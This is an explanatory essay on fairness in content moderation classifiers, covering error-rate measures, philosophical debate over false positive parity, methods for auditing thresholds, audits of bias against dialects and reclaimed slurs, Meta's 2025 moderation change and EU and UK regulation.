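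An error rate also doesn't show how bad the mistakes are. In *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, Kang and Mussmann (2026) used 1.8 million online comments that several people had each rated as toxic or not. They gave a mistake more weight the more the raters had agreed. An error on a comment that ten raters judged unanimously counts about seven times as much as one on a comment that split them six to four. One model misclassified 5.3% of comments, but its weighted error was 1.8%, so most of its mistakes were on comments that people disagreed about. Two groups could have the same error rate even if the mistakes affecting one were borderline and those affecting the other were glaring.

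### Would the publisher have done better in the other group?

In *Fairness in machine learning*, the philosopher Robert Long (2020) rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness in any setting. He imagines a teacher who marks papers from two discussion sections of 30 students. Every paper deserves an A or a B. In both sections, 80% of the papers given a B deserve it.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
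|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given by mistake | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A papers that got a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, in Section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that he was four times as likely to suffer this mistake as he would have been in Section 1. Long's answer has three steps:

1. A higher false positive rate gives the members of a group no reason to wish they had belonged to the other group.
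2. If a gap in some measure gives them no such reason, they have no complaint of unfairness based on it.
3. If nobody has such a complaint, the gap isn't enough to make the procedure unfair.

The argument depends mainly on the first step. Long points out that a B from this teacher has a 20% chance of being wrong in either section. If the teacher had marked Section 1 more harshly, giving 12 Bs and getting three wrong, a B there would have a 25% chance of being wrong. Filbert should then be glad to be in Section 2, even though its false positive rate would still be much higher (40% against 15%).

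An honest publisher might answer that the 20% describes the teacher's uncertainty, not hers. She knows that her post is legitimate, so she cares about the chance that the platform will remove a legitimate post, which is much closer to a false positive rate. But she needs the chance for a post like hers, and her group's rate averages over all its legitimate posts, including every birthday greeting. If the filter reads only the text, it would remove the same post from a member of the other group, so belonging to that group would not help her.

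That reply works less well when groups write differently. If a filter is more likely to flag African American English, a black user's joke might be removed when a white user's version of the same joke would stay up. The filter treats identical texts identically, but she still has a reason to wish she wrote like the other group. So Long's first step depends on whether we imagine her changing groups but keeping her words, or changing groups but keeping her meaning. Either way, the group's overall false positive rate is not a good measure of her problem.

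Long also argues that equal false positive rates can hurt a disadvantaged group. Suppose a government gives cash to people it considers likely to be rearrested. A false positive is then a payment to someone who would not have been rearrested. Because black defendants have a higher rearrest rate in the COMPAS data, equalizing false positive rates would require a stricter test for them, and fewer of them would get the money. A platform that offers support to users at risk of self-harm would face the same problem with the group that most needed help.

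The strongest opposing intuition is that innocent people in every group should face the same risk of error. Long accepts this where the decision-maker knows who is innocent. If 150 people are all eligible for a trip and 30 must stay behind, a fair lottery gives each the same chance of missing out. But a platform doesn't know which posts are legitimate, so it can't hold a lottery among them. The most it can do is treat posts the same way when the evidence about them is the same.

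However, Long allows that the false positive rate can matter indirectly. If a platform removes a large share of a community's legitimate posts, each further removal may do more harm than the last, for example because people stop taking part. That would make false positives more harmful for that community and justify a higher threshold for removing its posts.

### Hellman's defence of comparing errors

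Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar, thinks the comparison is more informative than Long does. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman 2020) starts from the difference between belief and action. A calibrated score indicates what to believe about someone, but what to do also depends on the cost of being wrong. In her example, a family finds a bat in the house, and a doctor recommends rabies shots for the baby. The baby almost certainly doesn't have rabies, but the disease is fatal if untreated. Hellman argues that fairness is mostly about how people are treated, so a measure of fairness should reflect how a system balances its two errors. Her measure, *error ratio parity*, compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups.

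Hellman reasons from criminal trials. A legal system can state its standard as a level of confidence, such as proof beyond reasonable doubt, or as a ratio of errors, such as the jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Courts that demanded less confidence to convict black defendants would plainly discriminate. Hellman argues that courts would discriminate just as much if they applied Blackstone's ratio only to white defendants.

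ProPublica's figures for COMPAS seem to show something similar. For black defendants, the false positive rate was 44.9% and the false negative rate was 28.0%, a ratio of 1.6. For white defendants, the rates were 23.5% and 47.7%, a ratio of 0.5. It looks as if the tool's designers worried more about missing dangerous defendants than about wrongly flagging others when the defendants were black, and the reverse when they were white.

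Hellman concedes that this appearance is misleading. The two ways of stating a standard are equivalent only for people about whom the evidence is equally strong, but error rates cover everybody. In the bullying example, the ratio is 0.06 for group A and 0.03 for group B, even though the platform applies a 67% threshold to both. She therefore regards a gap as a reason to investigate, especially when society has mistreated the group in the past, but not as unfair in itself.

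The investigation should look for inaccurate data. Arrest records reflect where the police patrol as well as who commits crimes, and reports of abusive posts likewise reflect who complains. It should also look for what Hellman calls compounding injustice, which can happen even when the data are accurate. If people who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend, a parole board that counts the abuse against them penalises them for a wrong that someone else did to them. A moderation system might do the same to users who attract a lot of harassment and sometimes answer it angrily, if it treats a history of angry exchanges as a warning sign.

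Hellman also replies to the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who would judge a tool by its total effect on a minority, including the protection it gives crime victims in that group. She imagines an exam that gives many well-prepared men poor grades. Unprepared men who never took the exam benefit because they face less competition for jobs, but their gain doesn't make it fair to the men who took it. By the same reasoning, a platform that holds gay publishers to a stricter standard can't justify this by pointing out that gay readers see less abuse. Those readers' interests matter when the platform chooses c, but those interests don't justify using one c for gay publishers and another for everyone else.

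Long and Hellman disagree less than they seem to, since Long also accepts that a gap can be a symptom of unfairness. They differ mainly in how much weight to give it. A gap is an unreliable symptom for two reasons. It almost always appears when base rates differ, and it can fail to reveal bias when the bias is worst. Suppose the people who label posts mistake all 20 of A's wrongly removed posts for bullying. Those removals now count as correct, so A's measured false positive rate drops to zero and A seems to be treated better than B. A platform that waited for a gap before checking its labels might never check them.

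Hellman is right that the gap is still informative, because it shows how many people would suffer if the data turned out to be wrong. This can help a platform decide which labels to check first, but it doesn't justify adjusting the filter until the gap disappears.

### Measuring a model's implied threshold

To apply the equal-threshold principle, a platform needs to know what share of posts scoring exactly at the decision threshold break the rules. Hardly any posts score exactly there, so an auditor has to use posts in a window around the threshold. A simple average of these posts gives too low a figure because most of them come from the lower end of the window. Bullying is rare, so low scores are more common than high ones.

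Bakalar and colleagues instead fit a straight line to the labelled posts in the window, relating each post's score to whether it breaks the rules. Posts nearer the threshold count for more. If *d* is the distance from the threshold to the edge of the window, a post at distance *x* gets the weight

[1 − (x/d)³]³,

which is 1 at the threshold, 0.67 halfway to the edge and 0 at the edge. The height of the line at the threshold is the estimate, which they call the *prevalence at the threshold*. A statistically significant difference between groups means that the system isn't treating their errors alike.

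Such a difference can be hard to detect for small groups. If the true share is 80%, even a simple average of 100 labelled posts has a margin of error of about eight points. With 100 posts from each group, an auditor could tell 80% from 60%, but not from 75%.

The method also doesn't cover posts that score far above the threshold. If a filter gives a friendly post a score of 0.99 because it contains a slur that the author's community has reclaimed, the post lies outside the window. An auditor therefore has to check separately what share of each group's highest-scoring posts break the rules.

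### Inferring a labeller's threshold

Platforms also employ people to label posts. Their decisions can lead directly to removals and also serve as training data for the model. A labeller gives only a yes or no, so the auditor has no scores to examine. Bakalar and colleagues address this by using *signal detection theory*, which psychologists developed in the 1940s and 1950s and have since applied to radar operators, medical diagnosis and policing.

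The theory supposes that a labeller who reads a post gathers evidence that it breaks the rules and flags it if the evidence exceeds some cut-off. The strength of the evidence varies from post to post. Among legitimate posts it follows a bell curve, and among violating posts it follows a second bell curve of the same width, centred further up the scale. The false positive rate shows where the cut-off lies on the first curve, and the false negative rate then shows how far apart the curves are. With *k* for the cut-off, *d′* for the distance between the curves and *b* for the base rate,

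k = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR),

d′ = k − Φ⁻¹(FNR),

c = [(1 − b)/b] × exp(d′²/2 − k × d′).

(Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a bell curve into a number of standard deviations from its centre.)

Suppose an auditor checks a labeller's decisions against an expert's judgments of the same posts, which are taken as the true answers. The labeller wrongly flags 10% of legitimate posts and misses 20% of violating ones, and 5% of all posts break the rules. The cut-off is then 1.28 and the distance between the curves is 2.12. Evidence exactly at the cut-off is 1.6 times as likely to come from a violating post as from a legitimate one. But legitimate posts outnumber violating ones by 19 to 1, so a post at the cut-off has only about an 8% chance of breaking the rules (odds of 1.6 to 19). By flagging such posts, the labeller acts as if a missed violation were about 12 times as bad as a wrongful flag.

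Suppose the labeller has the same error rates for a second group, in which 10% of posts break the rules. For this group, the implied threshold is 15% and c is under 6. The labeller is stricter with the group that breaks the rules less often, but someone who compared error rates would conclude that the labeller treats the groups alike.

Equal implied thresholds can hide a difference in error rates. A labeller who wrongly flagged 14% of the first group's legitimate posts and missed 30% of its violations would also have a threshold of about 8%, while making more of both errors. The two bell curves would be closer together. Bakalar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily tell whether such posts are harder to judge or the labeller is rushing out of indifference to the people who wrote them. They mention an extension of the theory that accounts for how long a labeller spends on each decision.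 The theory also gives wrong answers when posts fall into three clusters, such as obviously fine, obviously abusive and ambiguous.

Both methods depend on accurate labels. Suppose experts judge that 80% of a group's posts at the threshold are bullying, but a quarter of those are friendly banter that the experts misread. The true share is 60%, so c is 0.67, but the auditor calculates 0.25. The platform would then greatly overstate how cautious it is about removing the group's posts. More labels from the same experts wouldn't reveal the mistake. Weighting errors by agreement, as Kang and Mussmann do, wouldn't help either if every rater misread the dialect in the same way.

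### Whose posts systems misjudge

*Lost in Moderation* reports that Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that features of African American English were more strongly correlated with hate speech than features of white-aligned English. Training data can also be narrow. In one widely used collection of hateful tweets, one author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and one wrote 90% of the racist ones, so a model could learn to detect those authors' habits rather than hatred in general.

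*A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups* (2022) examined a model that Twitter used on English tweets. The model kept borderline abusive tweets from being recommended to people who didn't follow the author, but it didn't delete them. Human annotators labelled the training tweets, many of which the current model had scored as abusive or users were likely to report. Such a sample is good for finding tweets that the model penalised wrongly, and the study analysed those errors to build a list of keywords that attracted undue penalties. The sample is less useful for finding abuse that both the model and users missed, so Twitter also needed a broader one.

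*Lost in Moderation* tested five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries between March and August 2024. In a collection of long comments with explicit abuse, Amazon's service wrongly flagged 7.5% of harmless comments and missed 8.1% of hateful ones. In another collection, where the hatred was mostly implied, it missed 52% of the hateful statements. Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, missed 75% of those and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones.

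The results are grouped by the people the posts were *about*, who may not be the people who wrote them. In the most extreme case, the researchers gave Google's service 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them hateful, and it flagged 385. The researchers recognise that comparing error rates this way assumes that the labels are right and that each group's statements are equally difficult to classify, much as Bakalar and colleagues warn. To avoid comparing different posts, they also took a sentence, swapped a word such as "straight" for one such as "gay", and compared the two scores.

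Most minority terms raised the score, and terms for LGBTQIA+ people did so across every service and sample. Terms for gay people raised it by 0.24 on average. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the platform removes posts at 0.8, that increase would get a harmless sentence scored at 0.6 removed. But terms for Latino people scored slightly lower than "white" in most tests. Swapping the group terms is close to a test of Long's question, whether someone would have done better in another group, and these results suggest they often would have.

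Better training data seem to help. Bakalar and colleagues report that Jigsaw noticed its classifier was marking innocuous comments as toxic because they contained words such as "gay" or "muslim", so it added more neutral sentences with those words to the training data. In the 2024 tests, neutral sentences that merely named a group made up 6% of the false positives examined for Jigsaw's Perspective, compared with 15% to 27% for the other four services.

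A newer audit, *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), examines slurs that the insulted group has adopted for itself. It gave eight AI systems and Perspective 300 posts containing a racist, a homophobic or a misogynist slur. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each post used the slur in a reclaimed or a derogatory way. The systems agreed with the majority judgment little more than expected by chance, scoring between −0.10 and 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They did best on the misogynist slur and worst on the racist one, where almost every score was below zero. WildGuard, an open moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use.

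The systems would probably do better in use than these figures suggest. The judges were told to assume that the author belonged to the community, whereas the systems saw only the text. WildGuard's developers built it to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. The general-purpose models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and newer models may do better. The community members also disagreed about some posts. Still, platforms do reuse such tools for purposes their developers didn't intend, and a black user whose post is removed is harmed just as much when the model was built for something else.

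### Communities that bear both errors

The same community can have more of its posts wrongly removed and also see more abuse. An auditor can show this with Bakalar and colleagues' formula by adding up the errors separately for posters and readers. In the next example, each row covers the same number of posts and readers.

| Published by | Shown to | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
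| The community | The community | 30 | 10 |
| The community | Others | 30 | 10 |
| Others | The community | 20 | 60 |
| Others | Others | 20 | 20 |

Publishers in the community have 60 posts wrongly removed, compared with 40 for other publishers. Consumers in the community see 70 abusive posts, compared with 30 for other consumers. An auditor who compared only publishers would miss the second gap. They would find that the classifier missed 20 abusive posts from the community and 80 from everyone else, and might conclude that the platform was too lenient with other publishers, without noticing that 60 of those 80 posts reached the community.

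*Lost in Moderation* suggests how both gaps can arise at once. The services relied heavily on words that name a group, so they tended to flag posts containing those words, including plain descriptions and replies to hate speech, and to miss hostility that avoided them. Positive words such as "lucky" and "health" also caused errors. For LGBTQIA+ people, the services both over-flagged neutral mentions and under-flagged veiled attacks.

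Changing the threshold can't fix a filter that reacts only to a community's name. Suppose 100 posts name the community, of which 40 are attacks, and another 100 allude to it without naming it, of which 30 are attacks. The filter gives each post in the first set a score of 40% and each post in the second 30%. At a threshold of 35%, the platform removes 60 legitimate posts and misses 30 attacks. At 50% it misses all 70 attacks, and at 25% it removes all 130 legitimate posts.

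The filter's scores are calibrated, and if the platform used the same threshold for posts about every group, it would satisfy the equal-threshold principle and still serve this community badly. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe the same weakness in lending. A bank that scores applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history, can have calibrated scores and still refuse creditworthy people because of where they live. A platform that uses equal thresholds therefore also needs to check whether its filter uses the information that would distinguish a community's own posts from attacks on it.

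Telling a model to be more tolerant may not supply that information. Chance and Chang added a sentence to the instructions for ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, saying that reclaimed language doesn't break the rules. The model's estimate of how likely a post was to break the rules fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. It got better at recognising reclaimed uses, largely because it had been flagging too many of them. The effect resembled raising the threshold for any post containing a slur, so publishers gained and the people whom the slurs attacked lost some protection. Chance and Chang couldn't adjust the policy through instructions for two of the other systems, LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard.

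Knowing who wrote a post would help more. Hellman argues that a system may use race to decide which other facts count as evidence, as long as it holds everyone to the same cut-off. Under that approach, a slur would be weaker evidence of abuse when its author belonged to the group it insults. But Bakalar and colleagues note that platforms rarely collect or infer users' race, religion or sexual orientation, and that they sometimes couldn't check a system for fairness to a group because they had no data on who belonged to it. Gay users would have to tell the company their orientation before they could safely joke about being gay, and in some countries such a record could endanger them. People could also falsely claim to belong to a group.

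Chance and Chang would instead automate decisions only for posts whose meaning doesn't depend on who wrote them, and send the rest to human reviewers. The communities concerned would help write the rules. The reviewers would need to understand the community's language, or they would repeat the labellers' mistakes. Until they have reviewed a post, the platform can choose a milder response than removal, such as not recommending it to strangers. When a system can't avoid making more errors for one group, Hellman likewise favours reducing the harm those errors do. The milder response does less harm to someone whose post is innocent, but her followers can still see the post, and if it is an attack, its target may be among them.

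## Who sets the balance between publishers and consumers

When a filter's errors fall on different people, somebody has to choose c on their behalf. Bakalar and colleagues give that choice to the people who design a product and write its rules, and separate it from checking whether the system applies it. On a large platform, the same company usually does both and has its own money at stake.

### Choosing the weights and checking them

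Bakalar and colleagues sort questions about fairness into three levels. At the *product* level, a company decides what its service is for and how to trade one group's interests against another's. At the *policy* level, it turns those decisions into rules, such as a definition of bullying. At the *implementation* level, auditors check whether labellers follow the rules and whether models strike the intended balance between errors. Data can answer most implementation questions, but product and policy questions require value judgements.

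The division helps a company send a complaint to the right people. Suppose disabled users object that a platform leaves up posts mocking them. If the rules forbid such posts and the model misses them, engineers can retrain the model. If the rules allow them, retraining won't help, and whoever writes the rules has to reconsider them. An audit that finds equal treatment may show only that the platform applies a bad rule consistently.

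Bakalar and colleagues want experts and people who have experienced the harm to inform the value judgements. They leave the details of that process to later work, so they explain at length how to measure an implied threshold but say little about who is entitled to choose it.

### The company's own costs

A company that weighs publishers against consumers has its own stake in the balance, because each kind of error also costs it money. Suppose a wrongful removal harms a publisher by 10 units and a missed abusive post harms other people by 10. Then c is 1 and the threshold is 50%. A wrongful removal costs the company 1 unit, since it can't sell advertising beside a post it has taken down, and a missed abusive post costs it 0.5, since a few readers close the app. If the company counted only its own losses, c would be 0.5 and the threshold would be 67%. If advertisers then refused to appear near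 abuse, so that a missed post cost the company 4 units, its c would rise to 4 and its threshold would fall to 20%, even though the harm to publishers and consumers hadn't changed.

An audit wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would compare the system's implied threshold with the c the company chose, and the two could match.

Advertisers can also protect themselves without protecting anyone else. When Meta loosened its moderation in January 2025, the advertising agency Code3 (2025) pointed brands that wanted extra safeguards to outside firms such as Zefr. If those firms keep advertisements away from abusive posts, Meta loses less by leaving the posts up, but the people attacked in them are harmed as much as before.

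Politics can also affect the balance. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, named "recent elections" as a catalyst for the change (Ortutay, 2025, *Meta is rolling back hate speech rules along with fact-checking*). Isaac and Schleifer (2025), in *Meta to End Fact-Checking Program in Shift Ahead of Trump Term*, described Meta as repositioning itself for the new presidency. An election is a poor reason for changing c, because it doesn't change how much a wrongful removal harms a publisher. The new balance wasn't necessarily worse, though, since the old one may have been too strict.

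Sperry (2025), in *Meta's Announcement*, defends leaving the choice to companies and hopes for an end to government pressure on their editorial judgement. One good reason for this view is that a government that could set c could use it to silence its critics. Competing platforms can also offer users a choice of balances, though this protects some people better than others. A reader who is tired of spam can leave easily, but a creator would have to leave her audience behind, and the classmate in the bullying example may never have had an account.

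Meta's accounts show little sign that anyone has punished it. According to Xinhua's *Meta reports higher Q2 revenue, lower net income* (2026), revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 28% higher than a year earlier, and 3.6 billion people used its apps each day. Revenue can grow for many reasons, so these figures don't show that users or advertisers approved of the new balance, but they suggest that Meta can't judge from its income when its errors harm people too much.

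### Meta's change of January 2025

In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Zuckerberg (2025) presented the change as a trade-off in which Meta would catch fewer violations but also take down fewer innocent people's posts. In the United States, Meta replaced professional fact-checkers with notes written by users. It also loosened its rules on hate speech.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) explains the reasoning. In December 2024, the company was removing millions of items a day and estimated that one or two in every ten removals were mistakes. It therefore raised the thresholds of its automated systems, switched off some that made too many errors and required several reviews before certain removals. Its software kept searching for illegal and severe violations. For less severe ones, Meta began to rely more on users' reports, so somebody usually has to see a post before Meta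 considers it. Meta in effect lowered c for these less severe violations.

The table shows what Meta has reported since. The last two columns give *prevalence*, the share of all Facebook views that went to posts breaking the rule.

| Quarter | Wrongful removals | Bullying | Violent and graphic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 10–20% of removals (December) | 0.06–0.07% | 0.06–0.07% |
| Q1 2025 | Half as many in the US | 0.07–0.08% | About 0.09% |
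| Q2 2025 | Down more than 75% in the US since the effort began | Little change | Rose |
| Q3 2025 | Under 10% of removals on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram | Rose | 0.19–0.20% |
| Q4 2025 | Little change, apart from a bug that briefly more than doubled them | Little change | 0.15–0.16% |
| Q2 2026 | About 9% of removals on Facebook, 8% on Instagram | Little change | 0.20–0.21% |

Wrongful removals can become rarer because a platform judges posts better or because it removes fewer of them. SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that Meta's improvement partly reflects the second. The totals support this. Particle.news' *Meta’s Free-Expression Shift Slashes Content Takedowns as Harmful Posts Increase* reports that removals fell from nearly 2.4 billion to about 1.6 billion in a single quarter. By the third quarter of 2025, according to Particle.news, Meta was making over 90% fewer mistakes a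 week worldwide. If the mistaken share of removals fell from 20% to 10%, that would only halve the number of mistakes. To cut it by 90%, Meta would also have to make 80% fewer removals. (The estimates may not cover exactly the same removals, so this is a rough check.)

Publishers benefit when their legitimate posts stay up, but many such posts are still removed. Particle.news reports that Meta counted over 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and over 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or more than half a million a day in total.

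In the first quarter of 2025, users also appealed fewer removals and Meta restored fewer posts. We would expect this if Meta wronged fewer publishers, but fewer removals would lead to fewer appeals even if the same share of removals were wrong.

Consumers' losses are harder to measure. The share of views going to violent and graphic content roughly tripled between late 2024 and mid-2026. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's rise to the effort to reduce mistakes, so some of the publishers' gain did come from a change that harmed consumers. But Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes the next rise, and the rise in bullying, largely to new training for the reviewers who label the samples. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes the latest rise to real-world events. Meta also announced in March 2026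 that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence. With so many changes, nobody outside the company can say how much of the increase the January 2025 decision caused.

Some of the later changes helped both publishers and consumers. Between the end of 2025 and mid-2026, nudity fell from about 0.10% of Facebook views to under 0.08%. Meta credits the drop to language models that found posts its older systems had missed. Over roughly the same period, the share of Instagram removals that were mistaken fell from as much as 13% to about 8%.

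### What Meta's figures leave out

Meta counts wrongful removals in posts and missed violations in views, so its figures can't be used to calculate how many missed posts it accepted to save one legitimate post. Its c can't be calculated from them either. About 91% of Facebook's removals are correct, which matches the threshold for a c of 0.1, but that 91% is an average over everything Meta removed, including the most blatant posts. If Facebook used a single threshold, posts right at it would be less than 91% certain to be violations, and c would be higher than 0.1.

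The company also judges its own mistakes. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers relabel a sample of removed posts, sometimes with a second reviewer and a third to break ties. A mistake is therefore a removal that Meta's own rules didn't call for. When Meta changes a rule, it also changes what counts as an error. If it now permits an insult that it used to forbid, leaving the insult up is no longer a false negative and views of it don't add to prevalence, although the person insulted is no better off.

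Even under unchanged rules, the prevalence measure misses a good deal of bullying. Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* states that it includes only cases that reviewers can recognise without a deeper understanding of the context, which leaves out jokes that only a classmate's friends would recognise as cruel.

An average over billions of views can also hide a large harm to a few people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, studied nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that the group compared the six months before Meta's change with the six months after. According to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600, hateful comments from 6,900 to more than 30,000, and bullying from 15,700 to 39,900. If the categories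 don't overlap, each politician received an average of about 530 more abusive comments, or three a day, which would barely change Facebook's prevalence figures.

The Center blames Meta's decision, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. A new president took office in the same month, and arguments about his policies may have made people angrier. But the earlier six months included an election campaign, which might also have led to more abuse. A comparison with a platform that hadn't changed its moderation would be stronger evidence.

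The same people may have gained as publishers and lost as targets. EFF (2025), a civil liberties organisation, welcomed Meta's admission of mistakes and noted reports that some of them had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. Gay users should therefore lose fewer posts under higher thresholds, but they may also face insults that the old rules forbade. Figures for all users combined can't show which effect was larger for them. There is some evidence about abuse of Jewish politicians. The Jerusalem Post reports that the Anti-Defamation League examined comments on the pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress in early 2025 and found that antisemitic harassment rose almost fivefold.

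### Legal duties in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to enforce their terms proportionately and with due regard to the rights of everyone involved, including freedom of expression. That covers the publisher, the reader and the person a post attacks, but the act doesn't specify how much each one's interests should count, so it doesn't set c. Most of its other duties on moderation concern procedure.

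One duty is to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation, but a single rate can mislead. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) counts 23.8 million removals of ordinary users' content in the EU in the first half of 2025, 81% of them automated. Software made 99% of the spam removals but only 15% of the bullying removals. Spam accounted for more than half of the automated removals, so an overall error rate for automated moderation would mostly reflect spam filtering. A user worried about bullying decisions would need the error rate for the bullying rule, and for the human reviewers who made most of those removals.

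Platforms must also give reasons for their decisions and handle complaints free of charge, and they may not leave the outcome of a complaint to software alone. Someone who reported a post can complain if the platform leaves it up, so the procedure covers both kinds of error. The European Commission reports that users have challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since these rules began to apply, and that platforms reversed 30% of them.

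A platform can reverse 30% of contested decisions even if only 10% of all its decisions were wrong. Suppose it removes 100 posts, ten of them by mistake. If six of the ten wronged publishers complain, along with 14 of the other 90, the platform should reverse six of the 20 contested decisions. The four wronged publishers who didn't complain have no remedy.

A user who loses a complaint can take it to an independent dispute body. In the first half of 2025, such bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, accepts disputes about posts left up as well as posts removed, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech* reports that the centre received more than 14,000 disputes about suspended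 accounts, but the platforms supplied enough material for it to review fewer than 150 of them fully. In over 7,300 cases, it ruled for the user by default after waiting 30 days. The DSA doesn't make these rulings binding, so a user can win and still not get her account back.

On their own, these high reversal rates are weak evidence of whether c is too high or too low. The Commission found that 99% of moderation decisions in early 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms, and a reviewer who applies those terms correctly will uphold decisions that a stricter or more lenient company would have made differently. The Commission can act against a platform that neglects the procedures. Weatherbed, in *Instagram and Facebook are breaking the EU’s illegal content rules*, reports a preliminary finding that Meta did so.

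### Laws that push towards removal

Other laws make false negatives more expensive for the company. The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act requires platforms to take down illegal content swiftly once they know about it, and to treat a post as illegal if they have reasonable grounds to infer that it is. A platform that neglects these duties faces the same penalty as one that fails to check ages.

As safeguards for publishers, the act also requires platforms to pay particular regard to freedom of expression and to let users complain about removals. The largest services have further duties to protect journalism and political debate. These safeguards probably don't cancel the pressure to remove posts, because a platform can keep records to show that it considered free expression, but an illegal post left up for a week is plain evidence against it.

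In the earlier example, the company lost 1 unit from a wrongful removal and 0.5 from a missed abusive post. If it also expects to pay an average of 8.5 in fines for each missed post, its c rises to 9 and its threshold drops to 10%. A lawmaker can offset this by making wrongful removals more expensive too. If each one costs the company another 2 in complaints and disputes, c falls to 3 and the threshold rises to 25%. The DSA does this to a small extent, because a platform that loses before a dispute body must pay the body's fees.

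Meta's content restrictions in India have grown quickly. Fathima Zahra H (2026) reports in *Meta’s content restrictions in India surge 131-Fold to 54.4 Lakh* that Meta restricted access to 5.44 million items there in the first half of 2026, and attributes the rise to stricter rules and automated compliance. The total doesn't show how many were legal posts that the software blocked by mistake.

### Letting consumers set the filter

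A platform can let each consumer adjust her own threshold instead of choosing one for everyone. Suppose a post has a 60% chance of being spam. A reader who would put up with two spam posts to keep one good one has a threshold of 67%, so she sees the post. Another reader, who minds both errors equally, has a threshold of 50%, so the platform hides it from him. Each reader bears both errors in their own feed, so the decision is close to a same-person case, like a patient choosing whether to have chemotherapy.

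The publisher still loses readers, but her complaint is weaker than it would be if the company had removed her post, because she has little claim on the attention of someone who has chosen to avoid posts like hers. She could fairly complain about the default setting, since if only one user in 20 changes it, the company is still choosing for the other 19.

Personal filters don't protect people who are harmed by what others read. Students who share jokes about a classmate want to see those jokes, so they won't choose a filter that hides them. A filter also doesn't protect a child whose parents have turned off warnings about false medical claims.

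A platform can also set different thresholds for different readers. Since January 2025, Meta has continued to search for bullying and hide it from teenagers without waiting for a report. In the notation of Bakalar and colleagues, c(a, b) is higher when the consumers in *b* are teenagers. Publishers lose teenage readers but keep their adult ones, so the policy does not help a teenager whom adults mock among themselves.

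### Labels and reduced reach

When a classifier wrongly flags a post, labels and reduced reach harm the publisher less than removal would, because the post stays up. When the post does break the rules, they leave consumers and targets exposed to more of the harm. Meta's *Violent and Graphic Content* describes a warning screen that covers some graphic posts for adults, while the platform may hide them from under-18s. The screen helps a reader who fears only being shocked, because she can decide whether to look. It helps the family of a person in the video less, because other people can still watch it.

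Facebook's European figures fit this difference between harms. In the first half of 2025, Facebook reduced the reach of about nine million items after fact-checks. For bullying, it reduced the reach of only 2,119 items and removed almost 1.4 million. Reducing reach prevents some people from believing a false claim, but it helps a bullying victim much less if her classmates still see the post.

Labelling also produces errors, some of which harm readers. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) cites a study of COVID-19 warnings on TikTok in which 37.3% of the videos examined had a label although their information was benign, and 7.7% had harmful or misleading information but no label. A reader who sees warnings on sound advice may stop trusting the advice or stop noticing warnings. A platform may also be tempted to use labels more often than removal because they are milder.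 If a wrong label does a tenth of the harm of a wrongful removal but the platform makes 20 times as many of them, wrong labels do publishers twice as much harm in total.

Platforms still seem to prefer removal, at least for synthetic media such as AI-generated images. Sekwenz examined 153 million statements that platforms filed about such content in an EU database. Platforms reported removing the content in about 85% of the statements, reducing its reach in 12% and labelling it in 1%. The statements cover restrictions for any reason, so many of the removals may have been unrelated to how the content was made.

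Another drawback of reduced reach is that publishers may not notice it. A creator knows when her video disappears, but she can mistake a drop in viewers for a lack of interest. She can't appeal unless the platform tells her it has reduced her reach, as the DSA generally requires.

### How much appeals help

An appeal reduces the harm of a false positive only if the publisher appeals, wins and recovers some of what she lost, so the share of the harm that appeals repair is the product of three fractions. Suppose 40% of wronged publishers appeal, 80% of those win, and a restored post recovers half of its value because most of its readers would have seen it on the first day. Appeals then repair 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 16%, of the harm. A wrongful removal that was ten times as bad as a missed violation becomes 8.4 times as bad, which lowers the threshold for removal only from 91% to 89%. If all three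 fractions were 90%, appeals would repair 73% of the harm and the threshold would fall to 73%.

To justify a strict filter by offering appeals, a platform would therefore have to show that wronged publishers use them and get answers quickly. Speed matters most to people who earn their living from their posts. In TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*, Thomas Hughes, chief executive of Appeals Centre Europe, warns that a platform's decision can cut off a crucial source of income. By the end of August 2025, the centre had decided only 29 of more than 340 eligible disputes about YouTube, which had sent it no content.

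Consumers gain little from publishers' appeals because most never learn that a post they would have liked was removed. The DSA lets people challenge a decision to leave a post up, but only after somebody has found and reported it, so the classmate can't complain about jokes she hasn't seen.

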